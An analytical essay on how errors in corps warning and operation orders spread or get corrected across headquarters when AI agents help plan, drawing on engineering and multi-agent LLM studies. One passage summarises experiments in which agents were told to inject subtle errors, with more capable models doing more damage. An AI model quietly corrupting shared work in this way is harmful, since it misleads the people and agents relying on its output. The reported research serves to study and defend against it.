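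Newer models make fewer mistakes of their own than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, but using a better model may not help as much as one would hope. Kimi K2.6 solved more of the database queries alone than GPT-4o mini did, but it gave up a larger share of its right answers when it saw the draft (32% against 21%). No one has shown whether the strongest current models behave differently with a full operation order.

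Other differences would lower the rate. A test question ends with one answer, while a brigade staff works with the order for many hours, wargames its plan and sends soldiers to look at the ground. The staff therefore has many chances to notice an impossible march time before the attack.

The experiments cannot supply a survival rate for a real headquarters, mainly because none of them had a human reviewer between the agents. If an agent lets 80% of the division's errors through and the officers who review its draft catch half of those, the survival rate is 0.4. If the officers assume that the agent has already compared the draft with the division's order, the rate may stay close to 0.8.

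## Warning orders and the risk of planning on unfinished work

A division that plans from the corps's warning orders, instead of waiting for the operation order, inherits the errors that the corps staff will later find as well as those it will miss. In the 72-hour example, the corps sends its second warning order at hour 7, before its wargame, reconciliation and crosswalk. Suppose this order contains ten errors and the later checks remove six of them by hour 24. Under parallel planning the divisions receive all ten errors and have to remove six when the corrections arrive, whereas under sequential planning they would receive only the remaining four.

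Those six errors do no lasting harm if every staff reads the corrections and redoes the work. But the rework takes time, and each correction is one more message that a staff can miss.

Harrell (2026) reports in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* that in most of the large exercises in the Army's training program for senior staffs, divisions go straight from a rough concept to publishing the plan, without wargaming it. He is describing planning during the fighting, but a hurried staff could also skip the wargame before its first full order, which would then be hardly better checked than a warning order.

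### Wrong when issued, or right and then replaced

A warning order can mislead a subordinate because it is wrong from the start or because it goes out of date. In the first case, the corps commander may want the boundary between two divisions west of a road, but the corps's agent draws it to the east, which gives the road to the wrong division. In the second case, suppose the agent draws the boundary correctly at hour 7, but at hour 19 the commander chooses a course of action that moves it four kilometers. The third warning order shows the new boundary. In one division, the operations section redraws its map, but the supply section keeps working from the old boundary.

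More checking at corps could prevent the first failure but not the second, because in the second case the corps made no mistake. The old warning order was correct when it came out, so the supply section did not inherit an error. The first division made the mistake, and its brigades will inherit it if the division sends them an order with supply routes on the wrong side of the new boundary.

Car makers have a similar problem when engineers design parts around figures that are not final. Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, followed ten design decisions at a German manufacturer for four months and held about 100 interviews. They distinguish the precision of information (how accurate it is) from its stability (how likely it is to change). A unit boundary can be accurate to ten meters and still be likely to change the next morning.

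An executive at the company compared the problem to planning a kitchen while the architect is still drawing the house. His kitchen planners expected to get the usual floor plans six months earlier and did not understand that early plans were a different kind of information. A brigade makes the same mistake if it treats a warning order as an early operation order.

The corps could mark which parts of a warning order it expects to change. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, similarly recommends that intelligence officers use one color for what they know about the enemy and another for what they have guessed, because staffs otherwise plan against the guess as if it were certain. The corps could mark boundaries and timings the same way, although an agent that condenses the order for the next echelon may drop the marking, as summarizers sometimes drop the word "unverified".

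The more headquarters that have to notice a change, the more likely it is that at least one will miss it. If three divisions and nine brigades each independently have a 95% chance of noticing a change, the chance that at least one misses it is 46%. With three changes during the planning cycle, the chance that at least one headquarters misses at least one change is 84%.

Delay adds to this, because a brigade keeps working from the old boundary until the new one arrives. In *Complex Concurrent Engineering and the Design Structure Matrix Method*, Yassine and Braha call this information hiding, because a team cannot know about a problem that someone else has found but not yet reported. At one car company, stylists sent engineers new surface data only about every six weeks, while the engineers gave feedback weekly. Yassine and Braha identify such delays as the main reason problems that a team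 thought it had solved reopen late in a project.

Manufacturers keep track of finished drawings by numbering each version and recording who has it. *Framework for releasing preliminary information in product development* (2004) extends this practice to unfinished documents and describes trials of the method in two companies. A corps could do the same by numbering its warning orders, listing what changed in each, and requiring every division to report which number it is planning from. An ordinary file-comparison program can list changes to the text without a language model, but changes to a map overlay are harder to list in words.

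### How fast information settles and how much depends on it

In what engineers call concurrent engineering, two stages of a project that depend on each other run partly at the same time. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) set out conditions under which different kinds of overlap suit a pair of stages, and apply them to electronic pagers and car doors. They reject the common advice to overlap such stages as much as possible.

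The model uses two concepts. Upstream evolution is how information from the earlier stage changes until it is final. Some of it settles early, and some keeps changing until the end. Downstream sensitivity is how much work the later stage has to redo when that information changes. Lin, in *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, gives the example of a toolmaker who cuts a mold exactly to specification and has to rework it or make a new one if the designer then changes the product.

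Lin built both concepts into a simulation. Completed work in the later stage spoils at this rate:

rate of upstream corrections × downstream sensitivity × downstream work completed

The longer an error in a warning order goes uncorrected, the more work the divisions lose when it is fixed, because more of their planning already depends on it.

In a warning order, the two concepts might apply like this:

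| Item | When the corps is likely to settle it | What a change spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Task organization (which units serve under which headquarters) | When the commander approves a course of action, with small changes afterward | Most of the plan for a brigade that loses its bridging company, little for the others |
| Boundaries | At the same point, because they depend on the concept | Routes, artillery positions and permission to fire, for every unit near the line |
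| Timings | Last, often only in the operation order | Little if the staff counted from the start of the attack, more if the plan depends on darkness or on another unit's march |

These entries are judgments based on the sequence of planning steps, not measurements. They suggest that a staff can make its own plan less sensitive to changes in the corps plan. Pitts describes a plan in which one event takes 90 minutes, so the next must start at least 90 minutes after it. If the corps moves the first event by an hour, a staff that has set its later times relative to the first changes only one number. It still has to check whether the last event now takes place after sunrise.

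According to Yassine and Braha, overlapping two tasks usually helps when the later task is not very sensitive to changes in the earlier one and the receiving team can make a good guess at the final information. Boundaries meet both conditions poorly before the commander has chosen a course of action. River depth and road weight limits meet them much better, because the corps's decisions do not change them. A corps could therefore release the terrain study at hour 7 and either hold the boundaries until hour 19 or mark them as provisional.

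The same paper describes engineers who split up their information this way when designing a car engine's cylinder block. One team used to wait until others had finished designing, documenting and checking the product. The company studied which information the team needed from each step, then let it start earlier on partial results.

Terwiesch and colleagues describe two ways to work with information that may change. In iterative coordination, the receiving team plans on the current version and redoes the work when it changes. This suits cases where waiting does a lot of harm and the work is easy to redo. In set-based coordination, the team develops several alternatives in parallel, which makes sense when the extra alternatives take little effort. A division could prepare one plan for a boundary along the road and another for a boundary along the ridge four kilometers away. But the method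 does not work if the alternatives are unclear, so the corps would have to know that these were the likely options.

Starting early can delay the whole project. Lin simulated the development of a mobile phone whose designers worked in Shanghai and whose moldmakers were more than 1,000 kilometers away in Shenzhen. It was best to start the molds at once if coordinating all the changes would take 15 days, but to wait until day 16 if it would take 25. More frequent contact reduces rework but takes up working time. *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998) analyzes this trade-off.

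Two differences make it risky to apply Lin's result directly to armies. First, the simulation didn't let the later team find errors in the earlier team's work. Divisions do find such errors, as the second division could by working out its own march times, and an early warning order gives them more time to do it. Second, rework is worse for an army. Unlike a company that can delay a phone's release, a division usually can't delay the attack on its own, so it takes the extra hours from checking, rehearsal and sleep.

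### One wrong boundary, corrected after 12 hours

In an invented example, a corps sends its three divisions a warning order at hour 7. The order includes their rear boundary, the line between the ground they control and the corps's support area behind them, but the corps's agent has drawn it six kilometers too far back. The divisions place artillery, supply sites and reserves on the corps's ground, and at hour 11 they pass the boundary on to their nine brigades. The corps corrects it at hour 19. By then the divisions have used the wrong boundary for 12 hours and the brigades for 8, and 40% of their work depends on it.

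| Headquarters | Hours each | Total hours | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 divisions | 12 | 36 | 14.4 |
| 9 brigades | 8 | 72 | 28.8 |
| Total | | 108 | 43.2 |

The corps has made its subordinates lose about 43 headquarters-hours, where one headquarters-hour is an hour of planning by one whole staff. The brigades account for two thirds of the loss, even though they started four hours later, because there are three times as many brigades as divisions. According to Harrell, the Army authorizes nine people for a division's plans cell, so the three divisions' plans cells alone lose about 130 working hours.

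The elapsed delay is much shorter because the staffs redo their work at the same time. Each division needs 4.8 hours and each brigade 3.2, so if the brigades have to wait for the divisions to finish, they are ready eight hours after the correction.

Parallel planning is still better in this example. The other 65 headquarters-hours of work remain usable, and under sequential planning the subordinates would have done none of it by hour 19. This comparison does not include the time and effort needed to reverse actions based on the faulty plan, such as bringing back trucks that have driven to the wrong supply site.

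The loss depends heavily on when the corps finds the error. If the brigades pass the boundary on to their 27 battalions at hour 20, the figures are:

| The corps corrects the boundary at | Headquarters-hours lost |
|---|---|
| Hour 11 | 4.8 |
| Hour 15 | 24.0 |
| Hour 19 | 43.2 |
| Hour 24 | 110.4 |

The corps could instead check the boundary before sending it. If it holds the warning order back for an hour, twelve headquarters start an hour later, losing up to 12 headquarters-hours. On average, the check makes up for that delay only if it has at least a 28% chance of finding an error that would otherwise waste 43 headquarters-hours. A ten-minute check loses up to 2 headquarters-hours, so it needs only about a 5% chance. On these figures, a corps should check a few items that many subordinates will build on and send the rest unchecked. This calculation includes only lost time, so it understates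 the value of checking for errors that nobody would have corrected later.

### Pitts on gaps that staffs find late

Pitts, a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Command and General Staff College, explains why a weak plan gets harder to repair as execution approaches. If a commander notices a gap at the course of action briefing, the staff can fill it during normal planning. A hard question at the confirmation brief or backbrief is inconvenient, but the staff can still fix the problem. If the gap emerges at a rehearsal, the staff has to issue a change to an order that subordinates are already preparing to carry out. Repair is harder still once the operation has begun, and some staffs learn what was missing only in the review afterward.

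He once watched an airborne battalion finish rehearsing a night attack on an urban area in Germany, in which four companies were to follow the same route. One company commander asked in what order they would march. The battalion's senior officers had not decided, so they quickly made something up and left. The four company commanders stayed behind and filled several other gaps in the plan, including who would shoot where. They did not report any of this to the senior officers, who therefore did not know how their battalion would take the objective.

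The harm an error does depends on more than how hard the plan is to rewrite. Another battalion's staff had written its order to seize an airfield weeks before, and the plan was a route drawn to the airfield and a circle around it. In the review after the exercise, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used. They produced a much better one in 15 minutes, which they could easily have spared at any point before the attack.

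This evidence comes from experience at battalion level, and Pitts's diagram of how an order matures is conceptual and contains no measurements. His cases also concern missing detail rather than incorrect detail. A staff may find an incorrect detail later than a missing one. If the order of march is missing, somebody has to ask about it when the companies form up, but a misplaced boundary looks complete.

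### Faster warning orders, deeper plans and cheaper repairs

No one appears to have published a measurement of the rework that a faulty warning order causes, with or without agents. The effect of agents therefore has to be inferred from how they are used.

If every headquarters issued its warning order within an hour, as the brigade at Fort Polk did, without first checking what it had received, an error in a corps warning order would reach the divisions at once, the brigades within an hour and the battalions within two. In the boundary example, the error did not reach the brigades for the first four hours, only because the divisions were slow to pass it on. That delay was an accidental safeguard, and agents would remove most of it.

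Agents would also make repair cheaper. An agent might redo the dependent parts of a plan in 10% of the time the work first took, and officers might need another 25% to review the new version. Each lost hour would then cost only 0.35 hours to replace. With the same 40% of the work depending on the boundary, the cost in headquarters-hours would be:

| | Corrected after 4 hours | Corrected after 12 hours |
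|---|---|---|
| Without agents, as in the example | 4.8 | 43.2 |
| Agents pass the boundary down to the battalions | 13.0 | 56.7 |
| Agents pass it to the brigades, which hold it there | 5.5 | 18.9 |

With these invented figures, easier replanning does not make up for the wider spread if the unconfirmed boundary reaches the battalions. If a brigade officer withholds the boundary until the corps confirms it, agents cut the work caused by the late correction by more than half. The battalions can still receive the rest of the warning order and start preparing.

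The table is based on each staff spending its hours as before. An agent will probably get more done in each hour, so the first draft may already include march tables, supply requests and orders to companies when the correction comes. More of the plan would then depend on the boundary, and the 40% would rise. An agent can redraft a supply request in seconds, but a company that has already spent the night driving to the wrong place can't recover that time.

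If a corps staff knows its divisions can replan in an hour, it has less reason to settle a boundary before sending it, and may change it four times instead of once. Each change is another chance for one of twelve headquarters to keep working from the old version. The benefit of fast replanning also depends on officers reviewing the second draft as carefully as the first, which is hard to do late at night when most of the text looks the same.

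If the corps never corrects an error, none of the savings apply, and faster planning only means that more of the plan is based on the error when the operation begins.

### Fewer warning orders, or an earlier one with less in it

In January 2026, Harrell advised divisions that are already fighting to save time by giving the first warning order verbally and combining the second and third in one document. The combined order should give subordinates enough detail to plan in parallel and let the staff request air and artillery strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. This advice comes from a training program, not doctrine, and does not cover planning before the first operation order.

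Applying it to that first cycle anyway would give staffs fewer versions to track. The thirteen headquarters in the earlier example would write 26 documents instead of 52. But if the corps waited until it had chosen a course of action, the divisions would get nothing in writing until hour 19. In the boundary example, they would avoid the 43 lost hours but give up the 65 useful ones.

If the first order is verbal, someone has to type or transcribe it before an agent can use it, and different headquarters may write down different versions. Staffs also have no written original to compare with the new order when they later want to know what has changed.

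In an opinion article that the Government of Canada published in 2025, Captain Vincent Laderoute proposes changing when Canadian Army commanders issue warning orders. A commander now issues a warning order after analyzing his mission. Laderoute would have him issue one before that, after a quick study of the time available and the map. This "planning" warning order would cover how and when the headquarters will plan, but give no guidance on the plan itself. A second, "initial" warning order would follow only after the commander and his team had completed their mission analysis and assessed the other factors. The commander would issue a third after choosing a course of action.

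This arrangement gives subordinates notice without giving them much to plan on too soon. The early order contains no boundary, for example, so it cannot give them a wrong one. The protection is incomplete because the commander would also immediately pass on the warning order he had received from above. A battalion could therefore still receive the division's early guesses about the plan, even though its brigade's were withheld.

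## Whether collaborative planning catches errors or spreads them

In collaborative planning, a division's officers can object while the corps staff is still drafting. But they also see the corps's figures, often in the same meeting, before they have worked out their own.

### The case that contact exposes errors

Lower headquarters know things that the corps staff does not. A division knows how fast its trucks drive at night, and a battalion may have driven the road. Pitts gives an example from his time as a tank company commander in Germany. The battalion's operations officer showed him on the map where his tanks would stand to cover the infantry's attack, and Pitts pointed out that a large hill stood between that position and the objective. If the position had come in a written order, as a symbol on an overlay, the company might not have learned about the hill until it got there.

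A conversation can also bring out what a commander wants. At the Army's National Training Center, one brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that mostly told each unit how to do its job. At a briefing afterward, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. Slightly annoyed, the brigade commander named the one thing the battalion had to get right so that another unit could get through. That answer was arguably a better statement of intent than the written one.

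An early objection also saves work. In the example of the misplaced rear boundary, the subordinate staffs lost about 5 headquarters-hours if the corps corrected the boundary at hour 11, and about 43 if the corps waited until hour 19.

The broadest version of this case comes from *Planning: Complex Endeavors* (2007), a book that David Alberts and Richard Hayes wrote for a Pentagon research program. In its foreword, the Defense Department's chief information officer promises that sharing and collaboration will produce an organization able to use all the information it has. Alberts and Hayes are more careful, writing that nobody has tested the techniques enough to rely on them in operations. They were also concerned mainly with reconstruction missions in which armies, civilian agencies and charities have no common superior, whereas a corps and its divisions share a chain of command and a doctrine.

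### Five steps from a wrong order to a full correction

Contact corrects an error in a corps order only if all of the following happen:

1. A division has information that contradicts the error.
2. Its staff notices the conflict.
3. It reports the conflict to the corps.
4. The corps accepts the report and revises the order.
5. The revision reaches every headquarters that used the error.

Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8. One division gets through the first four steps with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If three divisions act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 79%. The revision then has to reach everyone, so the chance of a full correction is

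[1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³] × 0.8 ≈ 0.64

With a single division, the chance of correcting the error would be 33%. When a corps error spreads into three division plans, three staffs can also find it. But extra divisions help only with the first four steps. Five divisions would raise the chance to 74%, and no number could raise it above 80%, because the revision still has to reach everyone.

This calculation assumes that the corps responds to each report independently. If the corps would instead reject a second or third report for the same reason it rejected the first, the figure falls to 57%.

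The result is sensitive to the weakest step, as these variations for three divisions show:

| What changes | Chance of full correction |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every step has a probability of 0.8 | 64% |
| Only one division has the information, but it certainly has it | 41% |
| Divisions report only 30% of the conflicts they notice | 31% |
| The revision has to reach 12 headquarters, each with a 95% chance of receiving and noticing it | 43% |

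The river crossing resembles the second row. Three staffs may read the wrong crossing time, but only the second division knows its own march speed, so the other two cannot check the time.

### The case that contact spreads errors

People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the corps puts its draft on a shared screen at hour 8, with the crossing at 04:00. If he hadn't seen that time, a planner at the second division would have started from his own march tables and reached 05:00. Having seen it, he may look for a march speed that makes 04:00 work, and the speed he needs, 30 kilometers an hour, isn't absurd. He then tells the meeting that his division can do it.

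If all three divisions say yes, the corps staff will probably treat 04:00 as confirmed by three headquarters, although nobody has calculated it independently. This is worse than just having an unchecked figure, because an officer who later calculates 05:00 has to argue with four staffs instead of one.

Staffs also go along with a draft because they are tired. Pitts describes wargames, usually held late at night, in which one section after another soon answers "no change" and the planner gratefully writes it down. He recommends asking the sections whether they are sure, then naming something specific that could go wrong.

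Agents remove a delay that used to protect the divisions from errors in the corps draft. A human staff might not open the draft until it had finished its own terrain study. An agent can read the draft as soon as it appears and base every later product on it. In the one-way experiments by Gong and colleagues, even receivers that had already answered a question changed their answers after seeing a wrong message.

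This case is weakest in assuming that the shared draft has to come first. A corps can withhold its draft until the divisions have done some of their own work, and still meet with them afterward.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different steps. Anchoring makes a staff less likely to notice a conflict, while direct contact makes it easier to report one, persuade the corps and tell everyone about the revision. Suppose collaborative planning cuts the chance of noticing from 0.8 to 0.4 but raises the chances of success at the last three steps from 0.8 to 0.95. The chance of a full correction would then be 61%, almost the same as before. On these figures, contact helps as long as the chance of noticing stays above about 0.43. Even if the overall chance were the same, corrections would come earlier with contact. Nobody seems to have measured either change in a real headquarters.

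### Silent repairs and plans that no longer match

A division that finds an error may correct only its own copy of the plan, because that takes a minute and reporting the error to the corps may start an argument. The error then remains in the neighboring units' copies.

Suppose each of three divisions keeps an error with probability *s*, the survival rate, and otherwise corrects it without telling anyone. All three keep it with probability *s*³, and all three correct it with probability (1 − *s*)³. In every other case their plans disagree, which has a probability of

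1 − *s*³ − (1 − *s*)³ = 3*s*(1 − *s*)

| Survival rate | All three keep the error | All three correct it | Their plans disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 51% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 73% | 27% |

Disagreement is most likely when each staff catches half of the errors. Divisions that start with a miss rate of 0.9 have to lower it to 0.1 before mismatches are as rare as they were at first. The table understates disagreement for some errors. If staffs replace an invented passage point with different road junctions, they have all removed the error, but their plans still disagree.

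Coordinating with neighboring units prevents this kind of mismatch but can leave the higher headquarters uninformed. The four company commanders in Germany who stayed behind after the rehearsal agreed among themselves who would shoot where, so their plans presumably fitted together. Their battalion still had the old plan, with its gaps. If the battalion had moved ambulances or ordered mortar fire that night, it would have used a plan the companies had already replaced.

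Plans can also clash when no one has made a factual error. Pitts watched a British battle group whose commander had issued his intent but no detailed plan. Two tank companies attacked as he wanted, but they did so on a wide front without supporting each other, and their timing let the enemy defeat them one after the other. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes a similar danger between divisions. In one exercise, division boundaries were missing, so two divisions could have converged on each other from opposite directions even if each had a sensible plan.

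If a headquarters fixes an error without reporting it, a later correction can create a new error. In the river crossing, suppose the second division moves its departure to 01:00 to meet the wrong crossing time and doesn't tell the corps. The corps then finds its mistake and moves the crossing to 05:00. The first division shifts its attack to 03:00 and will hold the bridge by 05:00. If the second division thinks it has already dealt with the problem and keeps its early start, its first vehicles will reach the river at 04:00, during the fight for the bridge.

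### How well company commanders understood their battalion's plan

Commanders need to understand each other to correct a contradiction, and contact does not guarantee that they will. An experiment published in 2000 tested this understanding in four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion received a brigade order and had a week to write its own. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders, and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

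An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy had blocked the companies from completing their tasks, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the companies had completed their tasks easily and had to decide what to do next. Each company commander explained what he would do, and the battalion commander, who had already given his own answer, judged whether the company commander's answer matched his.

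The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the right action by accident. In three more, the battalion commander accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 matching responses, or 34% of the 32.

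The company commanders had already given their backbriefs, but those conversations had not aligned their plans with the battalion's for surprises like these. The three generous judgments also point to a risk in the fourth step, that a senior commander who hears roughly what he expected may not notice that a subordinate has told him something different. In this small sample, company commanders who had served under their battalion commander for many months did no better. The commanders who did well referred to the written intent and said they would coordinate with their neighbors before acting.

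The experiment is limited as evidence about inherited errors because it tested reactions to surprises after planning was over, and none of the orders contained a planted mistake. A backbrief may work better for a wrong boundary, because both officers can see it on the map. Training may also help. In a field trial with 49 company leadership teams, shared interpretation of the commander's intent improved after two hours of practice with short scenarios.

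### Agreement and refinement in large exercises

Warfighter exercises, ten-day simulated battles for corps and division staffs, show how higher headquarters work. Army observers publish accounts of what went wrong in them but rarely include counts.

A recurring problem is that headquarters agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. Campbell and Fujinaka (2025), in *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning*, describe an exercise in which officers constantly used the phrase "set conditions" for what had to happen before the next phase. Everyone agreed that conditions mattered, but they often had different ones in mind. Agreement in a meeting is therefore weak evidence that two headquarters have the same plan. This is not an argument against meetings, since staffs that never met could have had the same misunderstanding.

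The Army's definition of success in intelligence work raises a similar doubt. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) treats a shared understanding of the enemy as achieved when the senior intelligence officer gives an assessment and the subordinate intelligence officers concur after deliberate discussion. They would meet this definition even if they all placed the enemy on the wrong side of a river. The discussion might expose the error, but the observers found that corps and divisions lacked effective plans and defined processes for it.

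Harrell observes that when one planning cell in a division hands its plan to another, the new team asks questions and finds needed changes that the first team missed after days on the same problem. He wants the cells to do this face to face, which takes about fifteen minutes, because most handovers he describes are little more than files dropped in a folder. Supporters and critics of contact could both use this observation. The new team sees the gaps because it did not help write the plan, so a brigade officer who spends two days in the division's planning sessions may lose that advantage, even though he has more chances to speak.

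Artillery planning has a routine for this kind of correction, called bottom-up refinement. The higher headquarters sends down a list of planned targets. Subordinate units compare it with the ground and the enemy they can see, then send back changes by a deadline so that the higher headquarters can issue a corrected list. Subordinates do not have to volunteer an objection, because the higher headquarters expects a reply. The Army's observers want something similar for the wider plan, in which a corps "must require refinement from divisions". Harrell places this refinement in a daily operations meeting, while Campbell and Fujinaka ask planners to leave subordinates time for it.

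No published study appears to measure how many wrong targets this routine removes. It should help most with the third step, reporting, because a missed deadline shows that a unit has not reported. It helps less with noticing, because a unit that has not checked the list can still reply that it has no changes.

### Agents that answer back

Experiments on agents can vary which agents talk to each other while keeping everything else the same. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025, and gave every arrangement the same total reasoning budget.

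| Arrangement | Average success | Success on the planning tasks | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 46.6% | 56.8% | none possible |
| Several agents, no contact | 37.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| A coordinator exchanging messages with workers | 46.3% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Peers debating with one another | 47.7% | 33.2% | 3.2% |
| A coordinator, with some contact between workers | 45.2% | 34.6% | 12.4% |

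Agents that communicated did clearly better than agents that did not. Groups with some form of checking made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. But on the planning tasks, which involved making objects in Minecraft, every group did much worse than one agent alone. These tasks need only a few steps in strict order, and the groups used much of their budget on messages. A staff that spends its planning time in video calls has the same problem, but it cannot solve it by having one officer plan a corps operation alone.

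The group in the bottom row looks most like collaborative planning, with a superior in charge and some direct contact between subordinates. It had by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. It also had more accumulated calculation errors (26.4%) than the coordinator-only or debating groups (18.3% each), which is discouraging for march tables and crossing times.

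For the row without contact, Kim and colleagues joined the agents' outputs, and nobody compared them. They did not test agents that first worked alone and then compared answers, so the row is not a fair picture of divisions that plan separately.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without contact and 4.4 when they had a coordinator. These factors estimate the extra computing work that failed coordination causes, not the increase in failed tasks. The single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, so no group could have failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the growth in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table imply a range of 0.98 to 1.18. The factor based on computing work also had no significant effect of its own on success once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

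*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares those two factors, 17.2 and 4.4, with a theorem about coordinators. Suppose each of *n* agents makes an error in its part of the work with probability *p*, and any uncaught error makes the whole task fail. Without checks, the group fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, that limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). A drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would then mean that the coordinator catches about three quarters of the errors, but the main comparison by Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, so the theorem would limit the factor to 4 even without checks. The formula is still useful for a corps that collects reports from its divisions, provided the divisions' errors are independent.

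*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a group's results suffer when one agent is made faulty. The tests covered six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance dropped by 23.7% when messages went one way along a chain, by 10.5% when agents of equal rank talked back and forth, and by 5.5% when agents talked to each other under a higher agent.

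Huang and colleagues think the hierarchy did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer. In one of their systems, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so the faulty debater always has a rival. In the chains, a single agent wrote the code and no other agent offered a competing version. Part of the hierarchy's advantage may therefore come from having a second answer rather than from exchanging messages.

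With GPT-3.5, agents instructed to make subtle errors gradually stopped following those instructions and fixed the work when other agents asked them to. With GPT-4o, the faulty agents followed their instructions more closely and did more damage. A persistent source of error may therefore be harder to correct through conversation when the model is more capable, although an agent that has a wrong figure by mistake has no instruction to defend it.

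The researchers also tried to fix the two weakest systems by telling every agent that it could challenge what it received and by adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the best case, the two remedies together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. This suggests that an agent in a division should have explicit permission to dispute the corps order.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between agents did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one agent the same question several times and comparing the answers.

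None of these experiments settles the question for a corps order, where an error starts with the coordinator and the divisions have to catch it. Huang and colleagues put the fault in a debater or a worker, never in the judge, and the theorem also assumes that workers make the errors and a coordinator catches them. When Xie and colleagues gave a supervising agent a false claim, every worker ended up with it. This work with agents is therefore fairly good evidence that contact helps a corps catch its divisions' errors, but weak evidence that it helps divisions catch errors made by the corps.

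### Asking the divisions before showing them the draft

A corps can try to get the benefit of contact without the anchoring by asking each division, before sharing its draft, for the few figures that the division is best placed to know. Suppose it asks the second division how long it needs to drive 60 kilometers to the river at night, and the division answers three hours when the agent's draft allows two. The conflict is then in writing before anyone has a reason to defend 04:00.

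This gives the corps two versions to compare, as the judge had in the debates. It also relies less on anyone's willingness to object, because the second division only has to answer a question about its own trucks. The corps should keep the original answers, since a planner or an agent may change its figure after seeing the draft.

The method works only for questions that a division can answer without knowing the plan. A corps can ask at hour 7 about march times, readiness and bridging equipment, but it cannot ask where the boundary should run until it has decided who attacks where. It also has to guess which figures to ask about, and may miss the one its agent got wrong.

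### Withdrawing an error from every plan that used it

After an error is found, the last step is getthe revision to everyone. If every other step has a 0.8 chance of success, raising the chance of this one from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the chance of a full correction from 64% to 75%. The same improvement in any one of the first four steps lifts it only to 69%. Delivery also looks like the easiest step to improve, because it depends on records rather than judgment.

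To withdraw an error, the corps needs to know which plans used the wrong item. Numbering each version of an order shows which document a division has, but not what it took from it. In the river crossing, a record for the single item "crossing starts at 04:00" might look like this:

| Headquarters | What it did with the item | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| First division | Planned smoke from 04:00 to 05:00 | Move the smoke to 05:00 |
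| 1st Brigade | Engages the enemy reserve at 01:30 | Engage at 02:30 |
| 2nd Brigade | Attacks at 02:00 | Attack at 03:00 |
| 3rd Brigade | Copied the time for information | The copied time only |
| Second division | Leaves at 01:00 instead of 02:00, its own repair | Go back to 02:00 |

A text search for "04:00" would find 3rd Brigade's order, where nothing depends on the time. It could miss 1st Brigade's order, which may contain only the 01:30 that its planners calculated from 04:00. The record therefore has to track each item and the figures that staffs calculate from it. It also has to include local repairs, or the second division will arrive an hour early.

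The notice then goes to every headquarters on the list. It should give the wrong value and the right one, name the derived figures to recalculate, and ask for a reply. The corps can telephone any headquarters that has not replied. Reissuing the whole order with one changed time on page 14 is a much less reliable way to correct the error.

Agents could keep much of this record as they work, because software can log every item an agent opens. But the log is only a rough guide to what the agent used. If an agent reads the whole corps order, the log will list every item in it, and the corps would again be notifying everyone about everything. To avoid this, the agent would have to note which earlier item each time or place it writes into a plan came from.

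Collaborative planning makes it harder to keep a record of where a plan's figures came from. When an officer hears 04:00 on a video call and writes it in his notebook, no system records that his plan now depends on it. A corps could require staffs to enter the source of any figure they hear before using it in a plan, but officers will skip that step when they are in a hurry. No trial of such a record in a corps or division appears to have been published, so nobody knows how completely a busy staff would keep it.

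## Whether checks at different headquarters are independent

The branching sum and the correction chain both assumed that headquarters check orders independently. Two checks are independent if the second headquarters is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first missed it. Suppose a division and one of its brigades each miss half of all errors. If the checks are independent, the brigade catches half of what the division missed, and a quarter of the errors get past both. If both staffs look for the same things in the same way, the brigade may miss everything the division missed. Its check then catches no further errors, even though it would catch half the errors in an order nobody had checked.

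If the two staffs miss errors at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance

The covariance measures how much the errors that are hard for one staff to catch are also hard for the other. It is zero for independent checks and 0.25 for two staffs that miss exactly the same half of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a formula of this kind to software that language models both write and test. It treats independence as a property of a pair, because a reviewer can be independent of one author and not of another. An army therefore can't approve an agent once as an "independent checker" and then use it as one everywhere.

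Human staffs are not fully independent either. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programs that people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. A wrong march time is hard for most staffs to notice, so checks at different headquarters would be partly dependent even without AI.

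### What headquarters can share

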